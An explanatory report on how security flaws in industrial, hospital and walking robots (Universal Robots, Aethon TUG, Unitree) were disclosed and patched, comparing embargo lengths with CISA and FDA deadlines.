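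Over five days, Alias and outside contributors published 86 bugs in what Alias called the week of Universal Robots bugs. Alias gave 76% of them a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher. The total is a little misleading because many of the bugs were known flaws in outdated copies of common software such as Python and Bash. The developers of that software had already fixed them, but Universal Robots still had to put the newer versions into its firmware and check that the robot worked.

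Other bugs were specific to the robots. Bernhard Dieber, a researcher at the Austrian institute Joanneum Research and co-author of the database paper, reported that the Dashboard Server had no login. This service lets other computers control the robot's basic functions, so anyone who could reach it over the network could start and stop programs, shut the robot down or reset its safety system.

Alias Robotics kept its exploits out of the public release but included them in a toolbox for researchers who bought a licence. In a press release that week, it also offered to advise owners on security. Alias stood to gain from alarming Universal Robots' customers, so there is reason for caution about its claims that the manufacturer didn't care. The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger, because outsiders submitted some of them and the US National Vulnerability Database gave at least one the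 same score as Alias did.

Universal Robots held that factories should protect the network to which the robot connects. Jacob Bom Madsen, a software product manager at the company, defended this approach on a forum for robot users. He wrote that the robots were meant for networks of trusted devices and that this openness made it easier to connect cameras and other equipment. He said he had never seen factory equipment exposed to the internet without a firewall. He added that someone with physical access could damage the robot with a hammer anyway.

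Alias replied in the same discussion that factory networks often connect to office networks and that companies often don't separate the two properly. This is the weak point in Madsen's argument, because an intruder who gets into an office computer may never need to enter the factory. The comparison with a hammer also has limits, because a person with a hammer has to stand next to the robot and can damage only one at a time, while a network attacker might move several arms with people beside them.

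Universal Robots later gave owners more protection. In April 2022, two years after the vulnerability was published, the company wrote in a statement included in NIST's *CVE-2020-10264* that version 5.10 of its software had a configurable firewall and let owners send commands through an encrypted connection with a login. Owners had to set up the encrypted connection themselves. The company still described its older CB2 and CB3 arms as designed for trusted factory networks.

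### The motion server alert of August 2020

A motion server is a program on the robot's controller that lets another computer direct the arm. The other computer sends a stream of target positions, typically for each joint. The motion server passes them on and reports where the arm actually is. This setup is useful when the arm's movements depend on something outside the robot, such as a camera that locates parts on a conveyor belt.

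Many motion servers work with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of open-source robot software. The ROS-Industrial project adapts ROS for factories and uses motion servers to control arms from different manufacturers in the same way.

Many motion servers had no reliable way to check who had sent a position. In *Rogue Automation*, Federico Maggi of Trend Micro and Marcello Pogliani of Politecnico di Milano showed that an attacker on the same network could impersonate the controlling computer and send the arm to a different position.

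One patch could not fix this because each manufacturer had its own programming language and its own interface for receiving positions. Maggi and Pogliani studied eight platforms, from ABB, Comau, Denso, Fanuc, Kawasaki, Kuka, Mitsubishi and Universal Robots. Some of the languages lacked the cryptographic functions a program needs to verify a sender. ROS-Industrial wrote that the manufacturers offered no authentication for these interfaces and that its developers could not add any to the motion servers.

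A manufacturer could redesign its language, but factories already depended on programs written in the old one, and moving to another company's robots would be very expensive. Integrators write or adapt programs for particular sites, and Maggi and Pogliani found that programmers copy vulnerable code between projects. A manufacturer might therefore have no record of which motion server a factory was running.

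The problem varied in severity. Mitsubishi had built the function into its platform in a way that left little room for programming mistakes. ROS-Industrial noted that the researchers had tested the attack only with its software for Kuka and ABB robots, though it expected others to be vulnerable. Trend Micro (2020) counted 40 instances of vulnerable open-source code. Some came from manuals and demonstrations, so the count can't be used to estimate how many working factories were at risk.

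Trend Micro and Politecnico di Milano worked with ROS-Industrial on advice for owners before publishing their full findings. ROS-Industrial released its instructions on 23 June 2020. CISA, which had also coordinated with the researchers, issued its alert on 4 August, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *1 Alert, 1 Advisory and 1 Update Published* (2020). Trend Micro announced the research the same day and presented it at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

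Owners who read ROS-Industrial's instructions therefore had 42 days to protect themselves before the full research appeared. The instructions also gave attackers a useful hint by revealing that another device on the network could send commands to the arm. But the remedy was simple and did not require a patch. Owners had to put the robot and the computer controlling it on a separate network, and add a second network card if that computer also needed to connect to another network.

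CISA repeated this advice in *Robot Motion Servers* and told owners that the weakness existed in robots from many robot makers. It also passed on Trend Micro's recommendations to program more securely and keep track of all the code running in the factory. A small manufacturer with one integrator and no programmers could probably separate a cable easily but would find it much harder to review old robot programs.

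Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues (2020) built a tool to help with that review. *Detecting Insecure Code Patterns* describes the tool, which searched ABB and Kuka programs for dangerous code. Trend Micro was seeking a patent on the technology, so it had a commercial interest in promoting automatic checks. It later joined the ROS-Industrial Consortium.

The manufacturers' part in the response is less clear. ABB withdrew an app from its online store, but because of a different flaw, which let attackers read files from the robot. A few hundred users had already downloaded the app, and people kept sharing it on a forum. The maintainer of other vulnerable programs acknowledged two more reports. Maggi and Pogliani looked to future machines with built-in security to fix the underlying design.

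CERT/CC's exception for hard changes fits this case, since no company could have replaced everyone's interfaces within the 45-day deadline. An early warning was still useful because owners could act on it. The weakness may have lasted a long time. A July 2026 copy of ROS's *Setting up network with industrial robots* still states that manufacturers provide no encryption or authentication for motion servers, although the text may be much older than the copy.

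### The PolyScope 5 patch of May 2026

Vera Mens, a researcher in Team82 at the industrial equipment security company Claroty, found a new flaw in the Dashboard Server, the service that Dieber had criticized in 2020. The flaw, CVE-2026-8153, let anyone who could reach the service run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8.

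This time Universal Robots coordinated the disclosure through CISA and CERT/CC's VINCE platform. It fixed the flaw in PolyScope 5.25.1 and urged all customers to update as soon as possible. For those who could not, it recommended switching off the Dashboard Server if they didn't use it, or restricting access to trusted computers. Neither step required new firmware, but a factory that used the server to start its robots could not simply switch it off.

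The public notices appeared over six days:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The CVE record |
| 11 May | Universal Robots' advisory |
| 14 May | CISA's advisory |

Neither Universal Robots nor CISA states when Mens reported the flaw, so their advisories don't show how long the embargo lasted. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) lists 8 May as both the reservation date and the publication date, so the CVE number doesn't show it either. CISA's 45-day period can't be used to estimate the length, because Universal Robots cooperated.

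The CVE record also contained a potentially dangerous error. The instructions in MITRE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) told owners to install version 5.21.1 or later, but Lutra Security's copy of the record listed every version before 5.25.1 as affected. An owner with version 5.22 who read only the instructions would have concluded that the robot was already safe. Universal Robots gave the correct version in its advisory three days later.

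Universal Robots continued to stress that owners must secure their networks. It said attackers could exploit the flaw only if the Dashboard Server was switched on and reachable, and that its robots were not designed for direct access from the internet. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens agreed that the networks were generally not public. But she said they were often flat, meaning a computer in one part could reach equipment in another, so an attacker might get in without much difficulty.

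Madsen and Alias had disagreed about the same issue years earlier. In 2026, however, Universal Robots fixed the flaw even though it still expected the network to provide protection. By then the company also had a coordinated disclosure policy, which its May advisory cites. The advisory attributes the flaw to a failure to filter what users sent to the Dashboard Server and doesn't mention adding a login, so owners still had good reason to restrict access to the service after installing the patch.

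CISA knew of no exploitation when it published *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026). Its CVSS 4.0 ratings give "none" for effects on subsequent systems, which include human safety. CISA described the danger as an attacker bypassing a login and running code and, as in 2018, didn't mention that the arm might move. But Mens told SecurityWeek that the least severe outcome was complete control of one cobot, which might endanger people, and that an attacker could go on to compromise a whole fleet.

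### Control of the robot and control of its safety functions

The four attacks differed considerably in what they could do to the robot's safety functions.

| Attack | Control of the arm | Effect on safety functions |
|---|---|---|
| IOActive, 2017 | Arbitrary movement | Changed safety limits and disabled virtual boundaries and safety inputs |
| Alias, 2019 | Locked the arm and encrypted its programs | Disabled the default safety configuration |
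| Motion servers, 2020 | False target positions | Correctly configured safety system stopped the arm every time |
| CVE-2026-8153 | Complete control, according to Mens | Not stated by Universal Robots or CISA |

IOActive combined six flaws to replace the settings an integrator had chosen and hide the change from a common check. The arm could then exceed its intended speed and boundaries. This was especially serious for a cobot because the same settings protect people working within its reach. IOActive cited research from the École de technologie supérieure, an engineering school in Montreal, which found that even the fairly small UR5 could fracture a skull while moving slowly.

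IOActive also wrote that the attack disabled emergency buttons and sensors. Its explanation is about safety inputs that put the robot into a "reduced" mode when someone presses a button or a sensor detects a problem. Its worked example used the manufacturer's simulator, which has no physical safety circuits. The evidence that an attacker could change the settings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could defeat a hard-wired emergency stop.

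Alias disabled the safety configuration as part of its ransomware demonstration but did not use the arm to attack anyone. It found that the separate safety controller was also easy to access, but left attacks on it for future research. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warned that a more aggressive attacker could make the arm damage itself or hurt people, though they didn't demonstrate this.

The motion server experiment gives the clearest evidence of a safety system working. Maggi and Pogliani first misconfigured the safety system deliberately, then sent false positions that pushed the arm to the edge of its safety zone several times and made it hit an object hard enough to knock off the tool at its end. With the correct settings, the safety system stopped the motors whenever the arm went too far. An attacker could still cause unexpected movements within the permitted area and repeatedly interrupt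 production.

A factory that suspects an attack like IOActive's has to do more than install a patch. Under Universal Robots' safety instructions, as quoted by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a robot counts as a new system if anyone changes a safety setting, so the risk assessment has to be repeated. Before people returned to the robot, the integrator would have to compare its current safety limits with the original ones, and could not rely on the check that IOActive had defeated.

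For CVE-2026-8153, an integrator needed to know whether an intruder could change the arm's speed and force limits or only move it within them. If the intruder could change the limits, it would be prudent to keep people away from any unpatched robot the intruder could reach. If not, the existing limits might be enough to let work continue until the next planned stop. Universal Robots and CISA advised updating the software and restricting network access in both cases.

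## Hospital robots and the US medical-device deadlines based on patient harm

Aethon's TUG is a motorized cabinet that carries medicine, meals and supplies through hospitals, riding elevators and opening doors on its own. In April 2022, CISA published five vulnerabilities in the server that controls the robots, after Aethon had prepared a patch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets deadlines for fixing such vulnerabilities based on patient harm, but only for medical devices, and a delivery robot probably isn't one.

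### The TUG disclosure

Cynerio, a company that protects hospital equipment, found the flaws in December 2021 while working for a hospital. A researcher noticed unusual network traffic that seemed to involve elevator and door sensors, and traced it to TUG's server. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), the server carried out commands without checking whether the sender had permission, so an attacker needed very little skill.

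A TUG can carry hundreds of pounds. An attacker could have steered one down a corridor at a chosen speed and into a patient or nurse. They could also have switched off its navigation laser, opened its medicine drawers, cancelled a delivery or made it occupy an elevator that staff needed in an emergency. Cynerio took control of robots but did not try most of these actions because they were dangerous. It reported no test of whether a TUG's sensors would still stop it before it hit someone, so a collision is plausible but not demonstrated.

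CISA's advisory *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* gives a CVSS score of 9.8 to the flaw that allowed control of the robots, and scores between 7.6 and 8.2 to the other four flaws. It warns of "full control of robot functions" but doesn't mention people near the robots. The manufacturer's public statements concentrated on data. ST Engineering said the system did not handle sensitive data, while Cynerio listed patient records and live camera pictures among what an attacker could see.

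The Record's *Five zero days affecting Aethon hospital autonomous robots patched* (2022) supplies the two dates that show how long the repair took:

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the manufacturer learned of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | ST Engineering learns of the flaws | 0 |
| 4 April | Cynerio confirms that the patch works | 88 |
| 12 April | CISA and Cynerio publish | 96 |
| 13 April | The US health department alerts the health sector | 97 |

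The embargo lasted more than twice the 45 days that CISA allows uncooperative manufacturers. The danger to patients did not lead to earlier publication, but several hospitals had protection well before the embargo ended.

Cynerio immediately warned its customer, whose robots were not connected to the internet. It then looked for hospitals with internet-connected robots, found several in the United States and abroad, and had them notified too. Cynerio wrote that it could have controlled the robots in each of these hospitals from its own laboratory. It doesn't say whether it tested this by moving any of them, which would have been risky in a working hospital.

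Aethon changed the firewalls at hospitals known to have vulnerable robots so that nobody could reach the machines from the internet while it installed the fixes. According to CISA, Aethon checked every site using the product. A manufacturer can do this only if it knows where its robots are. CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that Aethon has dozens of US hospital customers, most with two or three dozen robots each.

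Even with the firewalls, someone already on a hospital's network could have used a laptop to take over a robot until the patch arrived. Cynerio saw no remedy except the patch or a complete reconfiguration of the operating system. At some hospitals, Aethon had to replace the firmware and update the operating system. The Record reported that all the fleets had received patches by the time of publication, but Cynerio still advised hospitals to check, because any system running software older than version 24 remained vulnerable. HHS's *ICS Advisory* (2022), the health department's alert, gave hospitals the same version number. Neither Cynerio nor Aethon knew of any exploitation.

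### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices already on the market. When a manufacturer learns of a vulnerability, FDA expects it to judge how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. The manufacturer can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate how exploitable the flaw is, and FDA suggests five levels for rating the harm, from temporary discomfort to death.

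The manufacturer combines the two judgements to decide whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled. It is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is low enough to accept, and uncontrolled if inadequate protections leave that risk unacceptably high. Protections outside the device, such as a hospital's firewall, also count.

Unlike the CVSS base score, this method assesses injury separately, and unlike CISA's SSVC examples, it puts a single death at the top level.

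Two of FDA's examples involve the same fault, an unused communication port that the manufacturer left open. In one, the device's design prevents remote firmware installation, so the risk is controlled and closing the port is a routine update. In the other, the risk is uncontrolled because an attacker could install firmware that affects the device's safety. A flaw that only exposes patient records counts as controlled, however serious the leak, because FDA defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to health.

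### The 30-day and 60-day limits

Federal regulations require manufacturers to report certain device corrections to FDA, including repairs of flaws with uncontrolled risk. FDA does not intend to enforce this duty for such a flaw if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim protection and draws up a repair plan.
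- Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, it fixes the problem, validates the change and distributes the fix.
- It actively participates in an information sharing analysis organization (ISAO), through which companies exchange warnings about threats, and gives that organization its customer notices.

Both limits are maximums, and FDA wants each step done as soon as possible. The customer notice must describe the flaw and its likely impact, list any available protections and state that a fix is coming. Like a coordinator's limited early warning, it doesn't have to explain how an attack works.

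The 60-day limit is the manufacturer's deadline for a patch. The FDA sets no date for publishing technical details and does not tell people who find flaws how long to stay silent. But a notice sent to hundreds of hospitals is hard to keep private, so the existence of the flaw may become public by day 30 even if the details don't.

A manufacturer that misses a limit loses the exemption and must report the correction to FDA. If it leaves the risk in place, FDA may treat the device as violating the law and take enforcement action. The exemption also requires the manufacturer to participate in an ISAO. In another of FDA's examples, an unauthorized person could reprogram an implant such as a pacemaker. The company distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but must still report it because it doesn't participate in an ISAO.

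### The guidance and section 524B in 2026

FDA's 2016 guidance remains current, but its recommendations are not legally binding. In an added preface, FDA says that new quality-management regulations took effect on 2 February 2026 and urges manufacturers to check them. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists no revision of the 30-day and 60-day limits.

FDA also has separate guidance for companies applying to sell a device, which it reissued in February 2026 to update references to the quality regulations (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). For reporting after a device is on sale, FDA refers manufacturers to the 2016 document. FDA also recommends that they record how long they take to patch vulnerabilities and how long patches take to reach devices in use, and that they analyse attacks that could harm several patients at once.

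Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding, took effect on 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity*. It covers "cyber devices", which the trade magazine 24x7 describes as generally containing software, connecting to the internet and having features that could be vulnerable to attack. A company applying to sell one must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure.

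The section also requires manufacturers to release patches. They must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible outside that cycle. Congress put FDA's idea of uncontrolled risk into law but didn't set a deadline in days. The section doesn't apply to applications submitted before it took effect, so an older surgical robot can remain exempt until a change to it requires a new application.

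### Whether TUG counts as a medical device

US law defines a medical device mainly as a product whose manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Components and accessories of such products also count. Aethon's TUG robot carries medicine to the people who give it to patients, and the company markets it as an alternative to human couriers and pneumatic tubes. A late delivery could harm a patient, as could a broken elevator, but that risk alone does not make a product a medical device.

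TUG is therefore very probably not a medical device, although this conclusion is based on the legal definition rather than an FDA ruling about TUG. FDA's list of cybersecurity alerts is consistent with this conclusion, since it has entries from March, June and September 2022 but none for TUG.

If the limits had applied, Aethon would have had until 5 February 2022 to warn customers and until 7 March to distribute a fix. Cynerio confirmed the patch on 4 April, four weeks after the deadline for a fix. Aethon might have argued that the firewalls had already made the risk acceptable, since FDA sometimes accepts outside protection as a long-term solution. That argument would have been weak while anyone on the hospital network could still steer a robot. FDA's definition of patient harm also would not have covered injuries to nurses and visitors who share the corridor with TUG.

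### A surgical robot that moves by itself

A surgical robot is clearly a medical device. Suppose a finder reports that someone on a hospital's network can make a robot's instrument move without the surgeon touching the controls. The table shows how a well-prepared manufacturer might respond. The timing is invented, except for the limits on days 30 and 60.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer receives the report and acknowledges it |
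| 3 | Engineers reproduce the movement on a test robot |
| 5 | They rate an attack as moderately easy and the possible harm as death, because the instrument could cut an artery. They class the risk as uncontrolled |
| 8 | They confirm that the robot can operate safely without the hospital network |
| 10 | The manufacturer tells hospitals and its ISAO, advises disconnecting the robot and promises a patch |
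| 30 | Last day for the customer notice, interim protection and repair plan |
| 45 | Engineers finish the patch and start validating the arm's movement, stopping and response time |
| 58 | The manufacturer distributes the validated patch |
| 60 | Last day for distributing the fix |
| After 60 | The manufacturer follows up with hospitals that have not installed it |

The manufacturer should send the notice on day 10, when it already has useful advice, because waiting until day 30 would leave patients exposed for another 20 days. Disconnecting the robot may control the risk temporarily. Disconnection does so in one of the FDA's examples, but the company still issues a patch within 60 days because staying offline is not a workable long-term solution. A surgeon operating from another city needs the connection, so disconnecting the robot would not work even temporarily.

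If a hospital reports on day 20 that the flaw has seriously injured a patient, the exemption no longer applies. The manufacturer must report the correction, and a separate regulation covers reports of the injury.

The harder case is a patch that fails validation on day 55 because it makes the arm slower to follow the surgeon's hand. FDA does not want a remedy to introduce more risk than the original flaw, so the manufacturer should hold the patch back, keep the robots disconnected and report to FDA. The rule is sensible here because a manufacturer that misses the deadline has to answer to the regulator, which is a much smaller penalty than having the details published while the robot is still vulnerable. A major design change may also need FDA's permission before release, which could push the repair past day 60.

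FDA's 50-page draft guidance on the design of surgical robots covers instrument motion, delays and cybersecurity, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements. The draft concerns applications to sell new robots, so it could make unintended motion less likely but would not replace the deadlines for flaws found later.

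### Using the rule for other robots

A version of these deadlines for factory or garden robots would have to count injury to anyone near the robot. It would also need a duty to report, because FDA's exemption helps only companies that would otherwise have to file a report. Other US regulators have their own powers over robots, but they could offer a similar exemption only if they required such reports. Manufacturers would also need a way to reach owners, which is harder for robot mowers sold through shops than it was for TUG hospital robots.

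Classifying the risk would also be harder. The maker of a surgical robot knows that its instruments go inside patients, but the maker of an industrial arm may not know whether an integrator has fitted a soft gripper or a welding torch, or whether a fence keeps people away from the arm. It would have to find out from integrators within 30 days or assume that someone could be standing next to the arm.

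The most serious objection to FDA's method is that manufacturers decide for themselves whether a flaw's risk is controlled. Universal Robots long argued that its arms belonged on trusted factory networks. Under FDA's method, it could have counted those networks as protection and called the risk controlled, which would have removed both the need to report and the 60-day limit. FDA expects a documented process, but a regulator may not see the reasoning until something goes wrong. It would help if someone outside the company checked any decision to call a flaw controlled when it could cause serious injury, though this would mean more work for the regulator.

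Sixty days will also be too short for some repairs. In 2021, Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed hardware changes to fix a set of flaws. Hospitals had to rely on temporary measures until replacements arrived. A factory robot with an outdated safety controller could have the same problem, and FDA's rule would work in such a case only if the temporary measures were effective.

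The 30-day notice also suits hospitals with security staff better than owners of household robots, who may not respond in time unless the advice is very simple.

The FDA has judged case by case whether patients should give up a useful device because of its security flaws. In March 2019, it advised patients with certain vulnerable Medtronic heart implants to keep using them as intended. Three months later, it recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps. A regulator for other robots would need enough expertise to make the same kind of judgment.

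There is little evidence that the deadlines have prevented injuries. In the cases on its alert list, FDA knows of no patient injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents, but it also knows of no deliberate attacks on specific devices in clinical use. The absence of injuries therefore doesn't show that the deadlines worked. The repair times that FDA now asks manufacturers to record would be a better test, especially if FDA published them.

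## Unitree's walking robots: two disclosures, 2025 and 2026

Unitree's walking robots include the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. In September 2025, researchers published a way to take over all four models, along with working attack code, after Unitree told them that repairs might take years. In 2026, another researcher reported flaws in the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells separately from the standard G1. The company fixed its servers and paid him, and he praised the company. Each embargo lasted roughly three to four months and ended before the robots had a confirmed firmware fix.

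### The Go1 backdoor

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who led the 2025 disclosure, already distrusted Unitree because they had found that its older robot dog, the Go1, started a remote-access service whenever it was switched on. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), anyone with the right access key could use the service to control the robot and reach other devices on the owner's network. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that outsiders could also see where the robots were and, without logging in, watch live video from any that were online.

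Unitree first heard of the suspected backdoor through a Twitter post in December 2023. Makris and Finisterre published their full findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company a day later. Unitree did not announce its fix, which AHA! dates to 23 March. The company says it changed the key on 24 March and closed the whole service on 29 March. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* criticizes Unitree for taking more than a year to act, but the 2023 post reported only an unconfirmed suspicion.

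In a statement published by TechBullion (*Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*), Unitree accepted that this was a vulnerability but denied that it was a backdoor. It said that the service was for demonstrating remote control, that anyone who logged in to the robot could see the files, and that the robots were offline unless owners connected them. It blamed the loss of the key on an outside cloud provider. AHA! wrote that no documentation supplied with the robot mentioned the service. Whatever Unitree intended, files that a programmer could find hardly informed buyers about the service.

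In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris said that deliberate vulnerabilities and sloppy development would be "equally bad". The Go1 case gave him and Finisterre good reason to think that publicity worked, since Unitree had acted within three days. But Unitree could cut off access to the Go1 by changing a key on a server, whereas the next flaw was in the robots themselves.

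### From first contact to publication

Makris found the new flaw on 14 April 2025, and a third researcher, Konstantin Severov, had a working attack 11 days later. Finisterre contacted Unitree on 14 May through LinkedIn, the programming site GitHub and email. The company apparently had no address for security reports, so he wrote to 13 other addresses, including those for sales, marketing and human resources. His subject line began "First, and last attempt to report another security issue".

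The dates up to publication come from the finders' own log in Makris and Finisterre (2025), *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Finisterre contacts Unitree | 0 |
| 28–29 May | Unitree creates a security address | 14–15 |
| 26 June | Unitree asks for more time | 43 |
| 20 July | Unitree says fixes may take "quarters or years" | 67 |
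| 20 September | Makris and Finisterre publish, with working code | 129 |
| 29 September | Unitree says it has completed most of the fixes | 138 |
| 7 October | AHA! confirms that recent updates leave the flaw open | 146 |

Unitree refused the finders' offer to demonstrate the attack in person and their request for a loaned robot. The finders' log gives no date on which they sent the company the full technical details, so Unitree may have estimated the repair time from an outline. In June the finders also pressed Unitree about the licensing of code it had borrowed from MIT, a separate dispute that probably made the discussions harder. Still, Unitree acknowledged in its July reply that the G1 had known vulnerabilities, and the log records no interim advice for owners. The finders heard nothing more after 25 July.

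The flaw was not fully secret for all of the 129 days. Makris had posted the robots' encryption keys on X in July, which removed one obstacle for any attacker studying the same Bluetooth connection.

Makris and Finisterre warned that hijacked robots could behave dangerously, and they were especially worried about police and military use. But they published because Unitree had stopped responding. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, publication would have been due on 28 June. Their log shows no contact with a coordinator, which might have issued a warning on that date that left out the attack code. They tried to alert Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force ignored them.

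### How Bluetooth set-up gave control of the robot

Owners connect the robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted these messages, but every affected robot used the same key, so a key extracted from one worked on all the others. The login check was also identical on every robot and easy to pass. The robot then passed the Wi-Fi details to its operating system without checking them for commands, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could disguise commands as Wi-Fi settings and the robot would run them with full administrator rights.

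The robot didn't need to be online, so a firewall could not block this attack. A hijacked robot could also use its Bluetooth radio to find and attack others nearby. AHA! pointed out that an attacker could walk the hijacked robot towards other robots, so Bluetooth's short range limits the attack less than it would with a fixed machine. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautioned that any spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots. Makris and Finisterre described the spread in their write-up but did not report testing it.

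On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree said it would release the updates in the near future. AHA!'s finding on 7 October doesn't contradict that statement, but owners still had no fix 17 days after the attack became available for anyone to download. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that Unitree also stressed that its robots work offline by default. That may have reassured people worried about spying, but working offline didn't protect the robots from an attacker standing nearby with a phone.

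CISA added its assessment to the public record on 30 September (GCVE database, 2025), ten days after the attack code became public.

It is harder to establish when Unitree fixed each model. By 2026, each G1 EDU had its own key, which suggests that Unitree had fixed the most obvious weakness on at least that model. In May 2026, however, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covered a demonstration by Benn Jordan in which a Unitree robot dog still ran commands hidden in a Wi-Fi password. Jordan's robot may have had old firmware, but anyone who met it in the street would have faced the same danger as before the fix.

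### Two ways into the G1 EDU

Olivier Laflamme had published flaws in the Go2 before he turned to the humanoid. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways to attach an attacker's code to a button on the robot's controller, so that the owner would run the code by pressing the button. With one of these flaws, the code stayed in place after a restart, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026).

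He then spent about three months on the G1 EDU and found two separate routes to full control of the computer that moves it.

The first was through the robot's AI chatbot service, which accepted files meant to add to the chatbot's knowledge but didn't properly check where it saved them. An attacker on the same network could plant a program where another part of the robot would run it. This was an ordinary file-handling mistake, so the attacker didn't have to trick the language model. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

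The second route again used Bluetooth set-up. Any nearby device could get the robot's key in encrypted form, and only Unitree's server could decrypt it. This was an improvement on using one key for every robot, but the server decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Once past the login, Laflamme found that the robot still mishandled Wi-Fi settings, and he used that flaw to take control.

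Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao had earlier exploited a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. CCC, the German hacker club behind the Chaos Communication Congress, included their talk in its 2025 programme.

Laflamme found the missing ownership check in May 2026. According to Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Unitree added it between 1 July and 6 August, about two months after his report. On 6 August the company paid him $5,000, of which $4,000 was for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the chatbot route. He called working with Unitree close to ideal. A researcher who had to buy the $20,000 robot would have lost money, but the payment was more than Unitree offered in 2025, when it raised only the possibility of a future bounty programme.

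The people who found the earlier flaws probably contributed to the change in Unitree's behaviour. Unitree created its security address while corresponding with them and advertised for security staff at about the same time. Bad publicity in September 2025, as the company prepared to go public, may also have helped. The US restriction on Chinese humanoid robots, which Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian site SecurityLab on 30 July, came too late to explain the change because Unitree had already begun repairing the server.

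Laflamme published on 27 August. If he reported the server flaw in the month he found it, the embargo lasted 88 to 118 days. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed firmware fix for either route at that point, so owners didn't know which version to wait for.

He warned that an attacker could disable the robot's collision detection and other safety checks. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and he wrote that it could do serious damage by running into a child or even stepping on someone's toe. The concern is reasonable because the computer he took over controls the robot's movement, but neither Paganini nor The Hacker News describes him switching off collision detection in a test. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth route a severity score that doesn't reflect this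 danger.

In a test with two G1 robots in the same room, Laflamme showed that a hijacked one could attack the other. How far such an attack would spread through a warehouse or a university campus is unknown.

### Why server fixes arrive first

A company runs its own servers, so its engineers can change the software once and protect every robot that depends on it. If the change causes trouble, they can undo it the same day. Owners don't have to do anything and may never know there was a problem.

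A firmware fix takes much more work. Unitree has to adapt it to each affected model and check that the robot still walks, balances and stops properly. If the fix changes how the robot and the phone app recognize each other, Unitree also has to update the app, which should still work with robots that have the old firmware. Owners must then download and install the update. Unitree says its robots are offline by default, and an offline robot won't get the update until somebody connects it.

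| Flaw | Where the repair was needed | Timing | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | Server | Two or three days after publication | Nothing |
| G1 EDU keys given to any account | Server | About two months after the report | Nothing |
| Bluetooth flaw of 2025 | Firmware | Still open 146 days after first contact | Install an update |
| G1 EDU robot software | Firmware | New version five days after publication | Install an update |

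The two server repairs took very different lengths of time, probably because the G1 EDU repair involved more work. For the Go1, Unitree only had to cancel a key for a service on a discontinued product. For the G1 EDU, it had to keep the service running for legitimate owners while refusing everyone else. That requires a reliable record of who owns each robot, including resold robots and those shared within a laboratory, and a mistake could lock customers out of their own machines.

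A server fix can also protect owners who would probably never update their products. In July 2026, SharkNinja fixed a flaw that had let a researcher control one of its robot vacuums with a certificate taken from another, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of vacuums may have been exposed, and none of their owners had to install anything.

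But the ownership check only partly protected the G1 EDU. The Hacker News reported that the Bluetooth route still worked for anyone who already had a robot's key, so an attacker who had collected keys before July could keep using them. The check had no effect on the chatbot route, which didn't involve Unitree's server.

Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says the update reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not tested it as of early December. The article describes his findings as one combined attack, which leaves some doubt about whether the update also blocks the chatbot route when used alone. Owners should still install it and keep the robot on a separate network until someone has tested the update against both routes.

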